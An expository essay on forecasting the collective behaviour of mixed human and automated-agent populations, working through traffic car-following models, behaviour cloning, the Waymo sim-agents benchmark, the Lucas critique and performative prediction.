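# Forecasting the collective behaviour of mixed populations of AI agents and humans before deployment

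## What a forecast of a mixed population must predict

A mixed population is a group in which people and automated agents act in the same environment and affect each other's results. Human drivers share motorways with cars that steer and brake themselves, human traders trade with programs, and people on social networks read and repost messages that software wrote. The operators and regulators of such systems mostly care about collective results, such as how many cars an hour a road can carry or how sharply a price swings. They would like to know those results before the automated agents arrive in large numbers, but most of the data they have at that point describe people interacting with other people.

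Traffic engineers ran into this difficulty early. In *Getting the Human Factor into Traffic Flow Model*, van Lint, Schakel and colleagues (2016) at Delft University of Technology considered the transition to automated driving. Automation may eventually make roads safer and raise their capacity, but first a growing percentage of vehicles, with many different levels of automation, will share the road with ordinary cars. For that period, they wrote, the simulation models then in use were "not valid to predict emergent properties of traffic flows". This was partly because nobody knew how drivers would respond to seeing someone in the next car reading the morning paper behind the wheel, or how such responses would affect safety and capacity. The group offered open-source software, OpenTrafficSim, in which other researchers could add explanatory models of the driver's mind to existing traffic models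 and test them, but did not claim to have the missing theory of behaviour.

Van Lint and Calvert (2018), in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation*, pointed out that traffic simulations had, paradoxically, always been able to represent automated vehicles but not realistic human drivers. The classic simulated driver follows a formula and by design never crashes. Knowing exactly how an automated car behaves is not enough to forecast mixed traffic, because traffic consists of interactions and the people in them may change their behaviour too.

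All this is the judgement of experienced modellers, as the 2016 paper did not test a forecast and find that it failed. The judgement also comes from a small group of researchers. Calvert, van Arem and van Lint repeat in *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation with automated vehicles* that most current models cannot properly account for the human processes in mixed traffic, but they work at the same university. Researchers in a quite different field have since reached a similar view. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), who use evolutionary game theory to study cooperation and culture, argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing behavioural models alone cannot capture the dynamics of societies made up of people and AI systems.

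### The basic terms

The automated share, p, is the fraction of the population that is automated. A road with no automated cars has p = 0, and one where three in ten cars are automated has p = 0.3.

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. An automated car's policy turns the distance and speed of the car ahead into braking or acceleration; a trading program's policy turns recent prices into an order to buy or sell. People have policies in this sense too, although nobody wrote them down and they shift with mood, habit and experience. (Where governments are meant, the term is "public policy".)

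Emergent behaviour is a collective pattern, such as a traffic jam or a price crash, that arises from interaction among agents and would not be found by studying a single agent. A jam can form even though every driver wants to keep moving.

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. For example, a modeller might adjust the distance simulated drivers keep from the car ahead until the simulated road carries as many cars as the real one. Validation means checking the calibrated model against data that wasn't used to calibrate it. A model calibrated and validated only on data from a road without automated cars may still be inaccurate when 30% of the cars are automated (p = 0.3).

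### Three orders of difference

*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on markets, online communities and laboratory groups, and sorts the causes of differences in behaviour between mixed and all-human populations into three orders.

First-order differences arise because machines act differently from people. An estimated 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter (now X) users are automated accounts that pose as people. These accounts post more than human users and converse less, so they would change the messages in circulation even if human users suspected nothing and behaved as before.

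Second-order differences arise from new kinds of encounter, between people and machines and between machines and other machines. In the experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues reviewed, people cooperated and shared less when they knew they faced a machine. High-frequency trading programs, which place large volumes of orders at great speed, tend to react alike to the same public information, so their trades are more correlated than those of human traders. The share of the population that is automated is a poor guide to how often each kind of encounter happens. In one set of Twitter interactions in the review, 19 per cent went from a bot to a person and 3 per cent from a person to a bot.

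Third-order differences arise because people, machines and their interactions influence one another indirectly. The presence of machines can change how people treat each other, and merely suspecting that some participants are automated may be enough to cause this change. In market experiments, human traders acted more rationally when algorithmic traders were present, which reduced price bubbles and brought prices closer to the asset's underlying value.

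A single motorway lane gives a simple example, with invented numbers. The headway is the time between one car passing a point and the next car passing it, so the number of cars per hour is 3,600 seconds divided by the average headway. If people keep a headway of 1.8 seconds, a lane of human drivers carries 2,000 cars an hour. Automated cars, in this example, can manage 1.2 seconds. If 30 per cent of the cars are automated (p = 0.3) and they are scattered at random, then in 49 per cent of pairs of successive cars both drivers are human (0.7 × 0.7), in 9 per cent both cars are automated (0.3 × 0.3), and the other 42 per cent are mixed.

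| Assumption | Average headway (seconds) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No automated cars | 1.80 | 2,000 |
| Automated cars keep 1.2 seconds behind every car | 1.62 | 2,222 |
| Automated cars keep 1.2 seconds only behind each other, and 1.8 seconds behind people | 1.75 | 2,062 |
| The same, and people follow other people 10 per cent more closely | 1.66 | 2,172 |
| The same, but people follow other people at a 10 per cent longer headway | 1.83 | 1,963 |

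A forecast based only on the automated car's shorter headway would predict an 11 per cent gain in lane capacity. The gain falls to 3 per cent if the short headway is safe only between two automated cars, perhaps because they can signal to each other. In that case, a modest change in how people follow other human drivers affects capacity more than the automated cars do, and the direction of that change determines whether the lane gains or loses capacity.

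The three orders also differ in how early anyone can observe them. An engineer can measure an automated car's headway on a test track. She needs several machines, if possible from different manufacturers, to see how they treat each other, and volunteers to see how people treat machines. Nobody can fully observe how people treat each other after months among machines until the machines have been there that long. Short experiments can give hints, but these depend on details such as whether people are told about the bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that a few undercover cooperative bots have raised cooperation in some groups, while groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. Other experiments with undercover bots also found no improvement.

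Their scheme is best taken as a checklist of causes. It includes no estimate of how large each one is, and their article is a narrative review of selected examples rather than a systematic search. The motorway calculation extends their idea to mixed traffic, which they left out because others had covered it at length.

### Descriptive and explanatory models

Every row of the table needed a number for how closely people follow the car ahead, which could come from either a descriptive or an explanatory model. A descriptive model reproduces observed behaviour with parameters fitted to data and held fixed, without representing what causes the behaviour. In such a model, the headway of 1.8 seconds would be an average from recordings of real traffic. An explanatory model represents the causes of individual behaviour, so that behaviour can change when conditions change. The headway would then depend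 on factors such as the driver's attention and sense of risk, and it could lengthen when the car ahead seems to have nobody driving it.

A descriptive model of a market might extend the pattern of past price swings, whereas an explanatory one would simulate traders with goals, information and limits on what they can afford to lose. In a social network, a descriptive model might fit the rate at which messages spread, and an explanatory one might represent why people pass them on.

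Models range from descriptive to explanatory, and many lie somewhere in between. Van Lint and Calvert write that the schools of traffic modelling have "different ranges of descriptive and (partial) explanatory power". In one common type of model, drivers leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. This partly explains the distance they keep, but the modeller may still take their reaction time from data and hold it fixed.

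Van Lint and Calvert's framework deliberately combines an ordinary formula for following another car with a model of how much mental effort the driver has available and how much of it driving and distractions use up. A set of functions connects the two layers. When demands exceed the driver's capacity, awareness may deteriorate and reactions may slow down, and the driver may compensate by taking fewer risks. Parameters that a simpler model would hold fixed therefore change with circumstances.

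More explanation does not always make a better forecast. Each added mechanism brings parameters that someone has to identify, calibrate and validate, and van Lint and Calvert count that effort and the extra computing time as drawbacks. An explanatory model with the wrong cause in it can also be less accurate than a simple average. If the causes are right, however, the model gives some basis for predicting behaviour under conditions that nobody has yet observed, such as a higher automated share. A fitted average gives no such basis unless there is a separate reason to think that behaviour will stay the same.

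### What a forecaster can state

Forecasts of a mixed population also differ in what they predict. The most demanding kind gives a specific value, such as 2,062 cars an hour at p = 0.3. To get that value right, the forecaster must know the machines' policies, the people's responses and the pattern of encounters fairly precisely.

A probability distribution, which gives the probability of each of several outcomes, can be more useful than a single expected value. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, high-frequency trading programs regularly reduce short-term volatility, but they amplified the "flash crash" of 2010, although they did not cause it. A forecast of the chance of a crash would have been useful, because a forecast of average volatility alone might have been right on nearly every trading day and still have given no warning of this one.

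Sometimes a forecast can at best predict the direction of a change, such as whether more automation will make a jam more or less likely, and even that can be hard to settle. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, an older paper on driver behaviour, reports that it was unclear whether automated acceleration control would improve or worsen traffic flow. Some investigations had predicted a benefit and others were more pessimistic. The direction is hard to predict because human drivers' slow reactions make traffic less stable, while their habit of looking several cars ahead, as van Lint and Calvert note, counteracts this. A machine that reacts faster than a person but looks less far ahead could therefore make traffic either more or less stable.

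The last kind of forecast gives a threshold, the automated share at which the system changes regime, for example from smooth flow to stop-and-go waves. Han and colleagues describe models from evolutionary game theory in which most individuals adapt their behaviour to what benefits them, and a small fraction of artificial agents that always cooperate is enough to keep cooperation stable in the whole population. How well this works depends on the intensity of selection, which is roughly how strongly individuals favour whatever has been more successful. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the models are highly stylised. Real agents vary a great deal, and one company's agents may act in concert, whereas artificial agents in the models are usually independent. So there is good reason to expect that a small automated share can sometimes have a large effect, but a much weaker basis for predicting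 the share at which this would happen in any particular population.

Success with one kind of forecast does not guarantee success with another. A model might predict the right direction but a very inaccurate value. A model that gives accurate values for every share up to p = 0.1 may fail to predict a threshold at p = 0.2. All four kinds of forecast are also conditional on the particular machines, their policies, and how people respond.

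Those conditions can change quickly. On the code-hosting site GitHub, more than 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) began with an AI agent in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. The figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported by the Japanese technology site @IT in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. They measure a share of activity rather than the automated share p, since one agent can open many pull requests and GitHub excluded bots that it could identify.

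The share of pull requests that projects accepted within two weeks also changed. In February, it was 83 per cent for those with agent involvement and roughly 86 per cent for those without. By September, it had risen to 90 per cent for those with agent involvement and had not changed for the rest, so a model calibrated in February would have wrongly predicted that the agent rate would still be the lower one. Better agents, more trusting reviewers or a change in the kinds of project that use agents could explain the reversal. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and each would suggest a different forecast for the following year.

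## Fitting descriptive models to current data

Monthly totals like GitHub's don't show what each participant did, but traffic researchers have much more detailed records. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) reviews many such datasets. One of them, highD, uses drone footage of German motorways to record the positions of 110,000 vehicles 25 times a second. A modeller can use such data to fit a rule for a single driver, then simulate many copies of that driver on a road to see what traffic they produce together.

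### Calibrating a formula

Many of these rules are car-following models, which compute a driver's acceleration from her own speed and the movement of the car ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published one of them, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in 2000, and Di and Shi (2020) list it among the widely used ones in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*. It consists of two equations:

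acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/s)²)

D = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is v minus the speed of the car ahead. D is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The other five symbols are the parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | The speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) |
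| T | The time gap she keeps to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| s₀ | The gap that remains when both cars stand still | 2 m |
| a | Her acceleration from a standstill on an empty road | 1.0 m/s² |
| b | The braking she finds comfortable | 1.5 m/s² |

The exponent 4 determines how gradually she eases off as she nears her chosen speed, and modellers usually leave it alone.

If this driver is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a car at the same speed, Δv is zero and D is 2 + 25 × 1.5 = 39.5 metres. Her acceleration is zero at a gap of about 48 metres, which is more than D because a driver near her chosen speed has little urge to close the gap. If the car ahead suddenly drops to 20 m/s, the last term adds 51 metres to D. The gap is now far too small, so she brakes at about 2.9 m/s².

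To calibrate the model, the modeller takes a recording of two cars, one behind the other. She keeps the leader exactly as recorded and replaces the follower with a simulated car that has the same position and speed at the start. The equations give its acceleration, from which she computes its speed and position a tenth of a second later, and so on to the end of the recording. At each of the N instants she compares the simulated gap with the recorded one:

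E = √( (1/N) × Σ (simulated gap − recorded gap)² )

E is the typical error in metres. A search program then tries other values of the five parameters until it can't reduce E further. Modellers often compare gaps rather than speeds because a speed error of only 0.2 m/s puts the car 12 metres out of place after a minute. They can repeat the fit for many drivers to get a spread of parameter values from which to draw a simulated population. They can then validate the model on recordings they kept aside.

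The formula is only partly explanatory because, once the fit is done, T stays at 1.5 seconds whatever else changes on the road. Models of automated cars may not be fitted to data at all. Di and Shi report that traffic researchers often use the human formulas with modified parameters, so that the car reacts faster or keeps a shorter distance. Academics have to make assumptions because the companies that develop automated cars are unwilling to reveal how their test fleets drive.

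### Copying recorded drivers

A car-following formula describes only how a driver follows the car ahead. Di and Shi consider this a weakness of all such models, because modellers need a separate model for changing lanes and have to redesign the model by hand for other tasks. They also doubt that a few parameters can capture how people plan ahead in busy traffic.

Behaviour cloning does without the formula. The modeller cuts the recordings into pairs, each consisting of a situation x (the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the map, the driver's own motion) and the action u that the human driver took in it. She then trains a policy π, usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ, to give the human's action when it receives the situation. Training minimises the average loss over all N pairs:

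L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ)

For a continuous action such as braking, ℓ is typically the squared error. If the human braked at 2.0 m/s² and the network predicted 2.4, the loss for that pair is 0.16. If the actions are discrete, the network gives each a probability, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gave the human's choice a low probability.

The choice of the loss ℓ affects what the copies do. Suppose half of all drivers wait behind a parked van and half pull out past it. Squared error is smallest for the average of the two actions, so a network trained with it might creep halfway out, which nobody in the recordings did. A network that assigns probabilities to the actions can learn that each is equally likely.

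Calibration, as described above, tests the simulated car over a whole journey, so its earlier mistakes affect the situations it meets later. Behaviour cloning scores each action separately, always in a situation that a human driver had reached.

### Why small errors compound

In an open-loop test, the other road users follow a recording. If the simulated car brakes too late, the car behind it still moves exactly as it did in the recording. In a closed-loop simulation, the car behind is also simulated and responds, which changes what the next driver sees. (Rahmani and colleagues instead call a test open-loop when the policy plans its whole path at the start and receives no feedback.) Open-loop tests need few resources, and their usual measure is the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions. But according to Rahmani and colleagues, there is growing evidence that this measure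 correlates poorly with the quality of closed-loop simulation.

The main reason is that a small mistake can take a cloned driver into a situation that no human driver in the data faced, such as being slightly too close to the kerb and going slightly too fast. Its training didn't cover what to do there, so its next action is likely to be worse. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift.

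A worst case shows how fast errors can compound. Suppose that a cloned driver makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 steps, that each step lasts a tenth of a second, and that the driver never recovers. A mistake then spoils all the remaining steps, so at first the expected time in error grows with the square of the run's length. On average, the driver spends 4 per cent of an 8-second run in error, but 25 per cent of a 60-second run. If ten such drivers share a junction and a mistake by any of them disrupts all the others, the average for an 8-second run rises to nearly a third.

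Real policies do often recover, and some training methods help them. In one, called DAgger, the policy drives and an expert then says what she would have done in each situation it reached. This works but takes a great deal of the expert's time. Kuefler and colleagues, whose work Rahmani and colleagues describe, instead trained a policy against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the policy's driving from that of people on American motorways. The resulting cars followed others and kept to their lanes more realistically than cars driven by cloned policies, particularly over longer runs. Rahmani and colleagues still consider keeping simulated traffic stable for more than 10 seconds an open problem, especially in dense cities.

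### How the Waymo challenge measures realism

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, set up a public competition for such simulators in 2023. The founding paper, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), proposed judging simulators by the probability they assign to what real road users did. Under the current rules, published on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 different closed-loop simulations of the next 8 seconds for all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene.

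Each scene has only one real future, so the 32 simulated futures are used to estimate probabilities. Suppose a car was really moving at 8.4 m/s three seconds into the scene, and 16 of the 32 simulations have it moving at between 8 and 9 m/s at that moment. The simulator then scores roughly 0.5 for that car's speed at that instant. If only one simulation had been in that range, the score would have been about 0.03.

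Waymo repeats this for ten features. Four concern motion (speed, acceleration and their angular equivalents), three concern interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three concern the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge and passing red lights). For each feature, the scoring program averages the log probabilities over time and converts the average back into a probability. It then takes a weighted mean of the ten results, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Even a perfect simulator would normally score below 1, because it has to spread its probabilities over everything the real drivers might have done.

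Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the red-light feature is new in the 2025 version and, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the calculations and weights change annually. That paper introduced SMART-R1, a simulator refined by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), which has one of the highest scores on the 2025 metric. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.7855 for it, compared with 0.3985 for a baseline in which everyone keeps a constant velocity. SMART-R1 did best on the map features (0.92) and worst on motion (0.49), which is unsurprising, since it is easier to predict that a car will stay on the road than how fast it will go.

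Progress since then has been slight. Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but its leaderboards remain open. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025* collects published results. Its best entry dated 2026 scored 0.7851, just under SMART-R1's 0.7858. A second Wizwand page, *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, lists a top score of 0.7865 without naming the model. These figures are second-hand, so differences this small mean very little.

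### What a high score leaves untested

Eight seconds is long enough for a driver to change lanes or yield at a junction, but too short for most traffic jams to form. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) therefore ran three simulators for 60 seconds. SUMO, which is widely used, has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. Its drivers follow fixed rules other than the IDM, and Liang drew most of their parameters from preset distributions instead of fitting them. The other two simulators, TrafficBots and SMART, an 8-million-parameter forerunner of SMART-R1, learned from recordings.

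| Simulator | Realism over 8 seconds (2024 metric) | Collision rate over 60 seconds | Off-road rate over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

TrafficBots outperformed SUMO over 8 seconds, but its performance then deteriorated badly. In one scene, a car left the road after 30 seconds, and by 50 seconds its path bore no relation to the road. Liang concludes that errors accumulate in learned simulators, but the results for SMART only partly support this, because its cars left the road more often than SUMO's and collided slightly less often. SMART's worst failures were concentrated, as in one example where cars turning left did not give way to oncoming traffic and several crashed in the middle of the junction.

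A high realism score does not guarantee good driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a small version of SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the best self-play agents, but it crashed more and completed fewer of its tasks. A simulator that looks human but crashes too often would be the wrong choice for forecasting accidents.

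For a mixed population, the most serious gap is that the score compares simulations only with the population as it was recorded. Each scene includes Waymo's own test vehicle, which entrants must also simulate, and Waymo judges it like the others, by how well it imitates the recording. Entrants must model this vehicle separately from everyone else, so that a new version of Waymo's software could in principle take its place. The score does not show whether the simulated people would then react as real people would. Rahmani and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental weakness of simulators with many interacting agents. Traffic may look highly realistic while the automated car repeats its recorded behaviour, but become implausible when the car does something else, for example because other drivers fail to brake.

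Researchers also do not have to vary the share of automated drivers. When they apply the metric to their own policies, they may test no mixture at all. In the realism test in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), for example, one policy controls every road user. Another experiment in that paper is more relevant to forecasting mixed populations because it tests each of several automated drivers in different kinds of simulated traffic, with aggressive and cautious drivers in some scenes. However, the simulated drivers did not always behave as labelled.

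The score also doesn't include collective results such as the number of cars per hour or the length of a queue. According to Di and Shi, whose account of the field predates the challenge, these results mainly concern traffic engineers, who want to know how automated vehicles affect congestion. Roboticists want a vehicle that drives well among a few others, and each community has built models for its own purpose.

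### When a fitted model is the better choice

Descriptive models are still a good choice for some forecasts. If an operator wants to forecast tomorrow's rush hour, with practically the same people in the same cars, a fitted model has an advantage because the recordings already reflect every cause of the drivers' behaviour, including those that no theory has identified. An explanatory model has to get the causes right before it can do as well. Simple statistical models have often performed competitively in economic forecasting contests for much the same reason.

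Learned models can also reproduce behaviour that nobody would think to write down as a rule. Liang lists behaviours that SUMO's rules cannot produce, including drivers inching forward in a queue to signal their intent, three-point turns, and cyclists switching between road and pavement. A cloned policy can learn these if they are in the data. So if a forecast depends on small manoeuvres at a crowded junction, a rule-based simulator may leave out the behaviour that matters.

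The case for fitting a model to current data is strongest early in deployment. Once some automated cars are on the road, recordings include people who cut in front of them, hesitate behind them or wave them through. A model fitted to those recordings captures these reactions without a theory of why people behave that way. If the share of automated cars then rises only from 2 to 3 per cent, nearly every encounter in the forecast resembles ones in the data.

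The argument weakens as the share of automated cars grows. If the cars mix at random and p = 0.02, a person follows an automated car in about 2 per cent of successive pairs, which gives plenty of examples in a large dataset, but only one pair in 2,500 consists of two automated cars. At p = 0.3 the proportions are 21 and 9 per cent, so pairs of automated cars are common. More data from the early period would help to model how people react when they rarely meet an automated car, but people who meet them all day may react differently. Economists call this problem, in which behaviour changes along with the conditions, the Lucas critique.

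### Carrying a fit to other roads

A model fitted to one road can fail on another even when all the drivers are human. In a recording of smoothly flowing traffic, Δv stays near zero, so the IDM's b (comfortable braking) hardly affects E, and very different values of b fit almost equally well. The modeller may then use the fitted value for a road with stop-and-go traffic, where b matters a great deal, even though the first dataset did not really determine it.

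Emergent patterns make such errors worse, because they depend on how a disturbance passes through many cars. Suppose one set of parameters shrinks each dip in speed by 2 per cent from one car to the next, while another enlarges it by 2 per cent. The two might be hard to tell apart in a fit to single drivers, but after 50 cars a dip of 1 m/s becomes 0.36 m/s with the first set and 2.7 m/s with the second. A model can therefore fit each driver in one dataset closely and still fail to predict the jams in another.

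There is also reason to expect learned models to do poorly outside the places they were trained on. Rahmani and colleagues point out that most of the leading datasets come from Singapore and a handful of cities in the United States and Europe. They warn that models trained on American motorways may behave implausibly in the dense traffic of South and Southeast Asian cities, where many kinds of vehicle share the road. This is their judgement, not a measured result. It is uncertain how much accuracy the models would lose, and whether predictions of jams would suffer more than predictions of individual movements.

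Their wider verdict is that data-driven models match recorded behaviour increasingly well but often can't explain it, and that this matters especially in mixed traffic. Models that represent attention, reaction time or the perception of risk could generate human mistakes that are rare in the recordings. They could also vary drivers in ways that mean something, for instance by making some of them easily distracted. And they would provide a basis for extrapolating to encounters that no dataset contains yet. (A language model fitted to records of human choices faces the same difficulty with new encounters.)

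Three of the six authors work at Delft, where van Lint and Calvert developed their framework, so the survey is not wholly independent support for the Delft view. But the other three include Vinitsky and Cornelisse, who have helped to build fast data-driven driving simulators. The survey also describes the limitations of the alternative, full models of the driver's mind. These models need hand-written rules, run in simplified surroundings, and typically take their parameters from small laboratory experiments.

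The survey therefore recommends building a few cognitive limits, such as delayed reactions, into learned models. A similar approach has worked for physical constraints. Mo and colleagues built the IDM and related formulas into neural networks, which predicted car-following better than either the formulas or ordinary networks did, particularly when data were scarce. This shows that a theory can make up for a shortage of familiar kinds of data. To test whether a theory of the driver's mind can do the same for traffic with a much higher share of automated vehicles, researchers would need recordings of the same kinds of encounter as that share rises. Rahmani and colleagues report that no such data exist at scale.

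## Why fitted models can fail when automated agents arrive

Until someone records the same kinds of encounters with many different proportions of automated agents, forecasters have to decide which relationships in today's data will still hold when the proportion changes. Economists have long faced the same decision when they predict the effects of new public policies from data on how people behaved under old ones.

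### Relations that depend on everything else staying the same

Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) illustrates the difficulty with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road could give a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction have much more autonomy, since they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the rest.

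Haavelmo's economic example was a simple model of savers, firms and banks. Prices rise when banks lend more than people save, and a high interest rate holds prices down by discouraging borrowing. Suppose that for some years the banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds savings. The data from those years will show prices rising whenever the interest rate is going up. An economist who fitted that relation might conclude that raising the rate pushes prices up, when in the model it holds them down. The relation fits well until the banks change their habit, but it can't be used to predict what happens when they do. Haavelmo used the term "confluent" for relations like this one, which result from combining several others.

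Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular dataset comes from it. The automated share has no factual influence in recordings from a road where p = 0, however large its potential influence may be. A modeller who keeps only the variables that improve the fit will leave it out. Haavelmo thought economists often made this mistake because their data looked simpler than their theories, and so they discarded the parts of the theory that could have explained later breaks in the data.

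He also did not believe that any formal method could identify the autonomous relations in old data. He wrote that finding them is an art that depends on factual knowledge and on good guesses about how the system works.

### Decision rules that change with public policy

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, directed a similar argument at the large statistical models with which economists then compared public policies. Such a model has the form

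next state of the economy = F(current state, policy variables, θ, random shock)

where θ stands for fitted numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra pound people spend. To compare two tax plans, economists changed the policy variables and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decision rules, and that people choose those rules partly according to what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the government's own rule, θ should be written θ(λ), and a change in λ changes both.

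One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax changes by assuming that firms regard each change as permanent. But a government that wants to stimulate the economy in a recession offers a temporary credit, so that firms will bring their purchases forward. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for about one. He calculated, using a model rather than data on what firms did, that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect that the assumption of permanence implies. He expected the ratio to be somewhat lower under more realistic assumptions about how quickly firms adjust.

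In another example, Lucas modelled sellers who see the price of their own goods and partly mistake general inflation for higher demand, so unexpected inflation makes them produce more. Data from a period when average inflation was steady would therefore show a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government raised average inflation permanently, sellers would come to expect it, and the extra output would disappear.

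Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters corrected them by adjusting the constants after a run of errors, which works as long as θ drifts slowly. But he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a new rule. A high realism score in the Waymo challenge has the same limitation.

His own alternative was to estimate how θ depends on λ, but he cautioned that people's responses become predictable only if they know the new rule and the forecaster understands it as they do. If a policy emerges from a series of unexplained decisions, θ may still change, but nobody can forecast how. He wrote that even the American investment credit of 1962 would be hard to assess accurately, because it was new and a forecaster would have to infer what rule firms thought lay behind it.

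### What carries over to automated agents

Haavelmo's argument applies almost unchanged to automated agents. Automated cars replace one relation, the rule for following another car, in a fraction of the traffic. Any fitted relation that depends on that rule, such as the average gap between cars, can then change even if every human driver behaves as before.

Lucas's argument concerns the human response. It holds only if the fitted numbers reflect rules that people choose or learn, and if those rules depend on what people expect from those around them. Both premises are plausible for drivers and traders, who have to anticipate what others will do.

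Lucas also assumed that people choose the best rule available to them, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, describe three ways in which a fuel tax might reduce consumption by more than the higher price alone would. People may take the tax as a bad sign for the economy and save more. The tax may make them care more about the environment. Or their annoyance may spread from person to person until they organise a boycott. In each case, an estimate based on years without a tax increase would be misleading, even if nobody calculated an optimal response.

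Lucas's proposal for replacing fitted models is harder to apply to automated agents than his criticism of those models. A government can announce a tax rule and keep to it, but automated agents come from several companies, which may keep the agents' policies secret and change them with a software update. People may not know which accounts or cars are automated. Lucas would not have expected a forecaster to predict how people respond under those conditions.

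### Why retraining does not rescue the first forecast

An obvious answer is to refit the model whenever new data arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges when predictions are performative, meaning that they influence the data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

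The central idea is the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of the predictive model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when someone puts that model to use. Ordinary statistical learning assumes that the distribution is the same for every θ. Perdomo and colleagues instead let it vary, but limit how much:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

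The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far probability must move, on average, to turn one into the other. The number ε is the sensitivity of the map. If ε is zero, the choice of model does not affect the data.

In each round of retraining, the modeller chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already gives the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Let γ be a lower bound on how strongly the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value, and β an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most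 εβ/γ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's cars use a prediction, θ, of how many seconds people will follow behind them. The larger θ is, the more sharply the cars brake, and people respond by staying further back. On average people leave 1.0 + 0.5θ seconds, so ε is 0.5. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition is ε < 1.

The company fits its first model to recordings of people following people, which gives θ = 1.6. Once its cars are on the road, people leave a gap of 1.8 seconds behind them. The company refits the model to 1.8 and people leave 1.9 seconds, then 1.95 after the next refit, and the gap gradually approaches 2.0. If people reacted more strongly, say by leaving a gap of −0.4 + 1.2θ, a prediction of 2.0 would still be stable, but retraining from 1.6 would move the prediction away from 2.0, to 1.52, 1.42 and 1.31.

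Some maps have no stable point. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app would have much the same problem if its forecast of a jam sent enough drivers elsewhere to prevent the jam. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when a small change in the model causes a jump in the data. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Retraining may still converge in a particular case.

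Even when retraining settles on a stable forecast, the first forecast was still wrong. The company predicted that people would leave a gap of 1.6 seconds, but they left 1.8, and later more. Each correction relied on data that did not exist until the cars were on the road. A regulator who has to decide beforehand whether to allow the cars has only the first forecast. If its error leads to crashes, a more accurate forecast a year later comes too late to prevent them.

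The stable model may also be worse for traffic. If the company had kept its first model, people would have stayed at a gap of 1.8 seconds. Retraining made the prediction accurate but also lengthened the gap.

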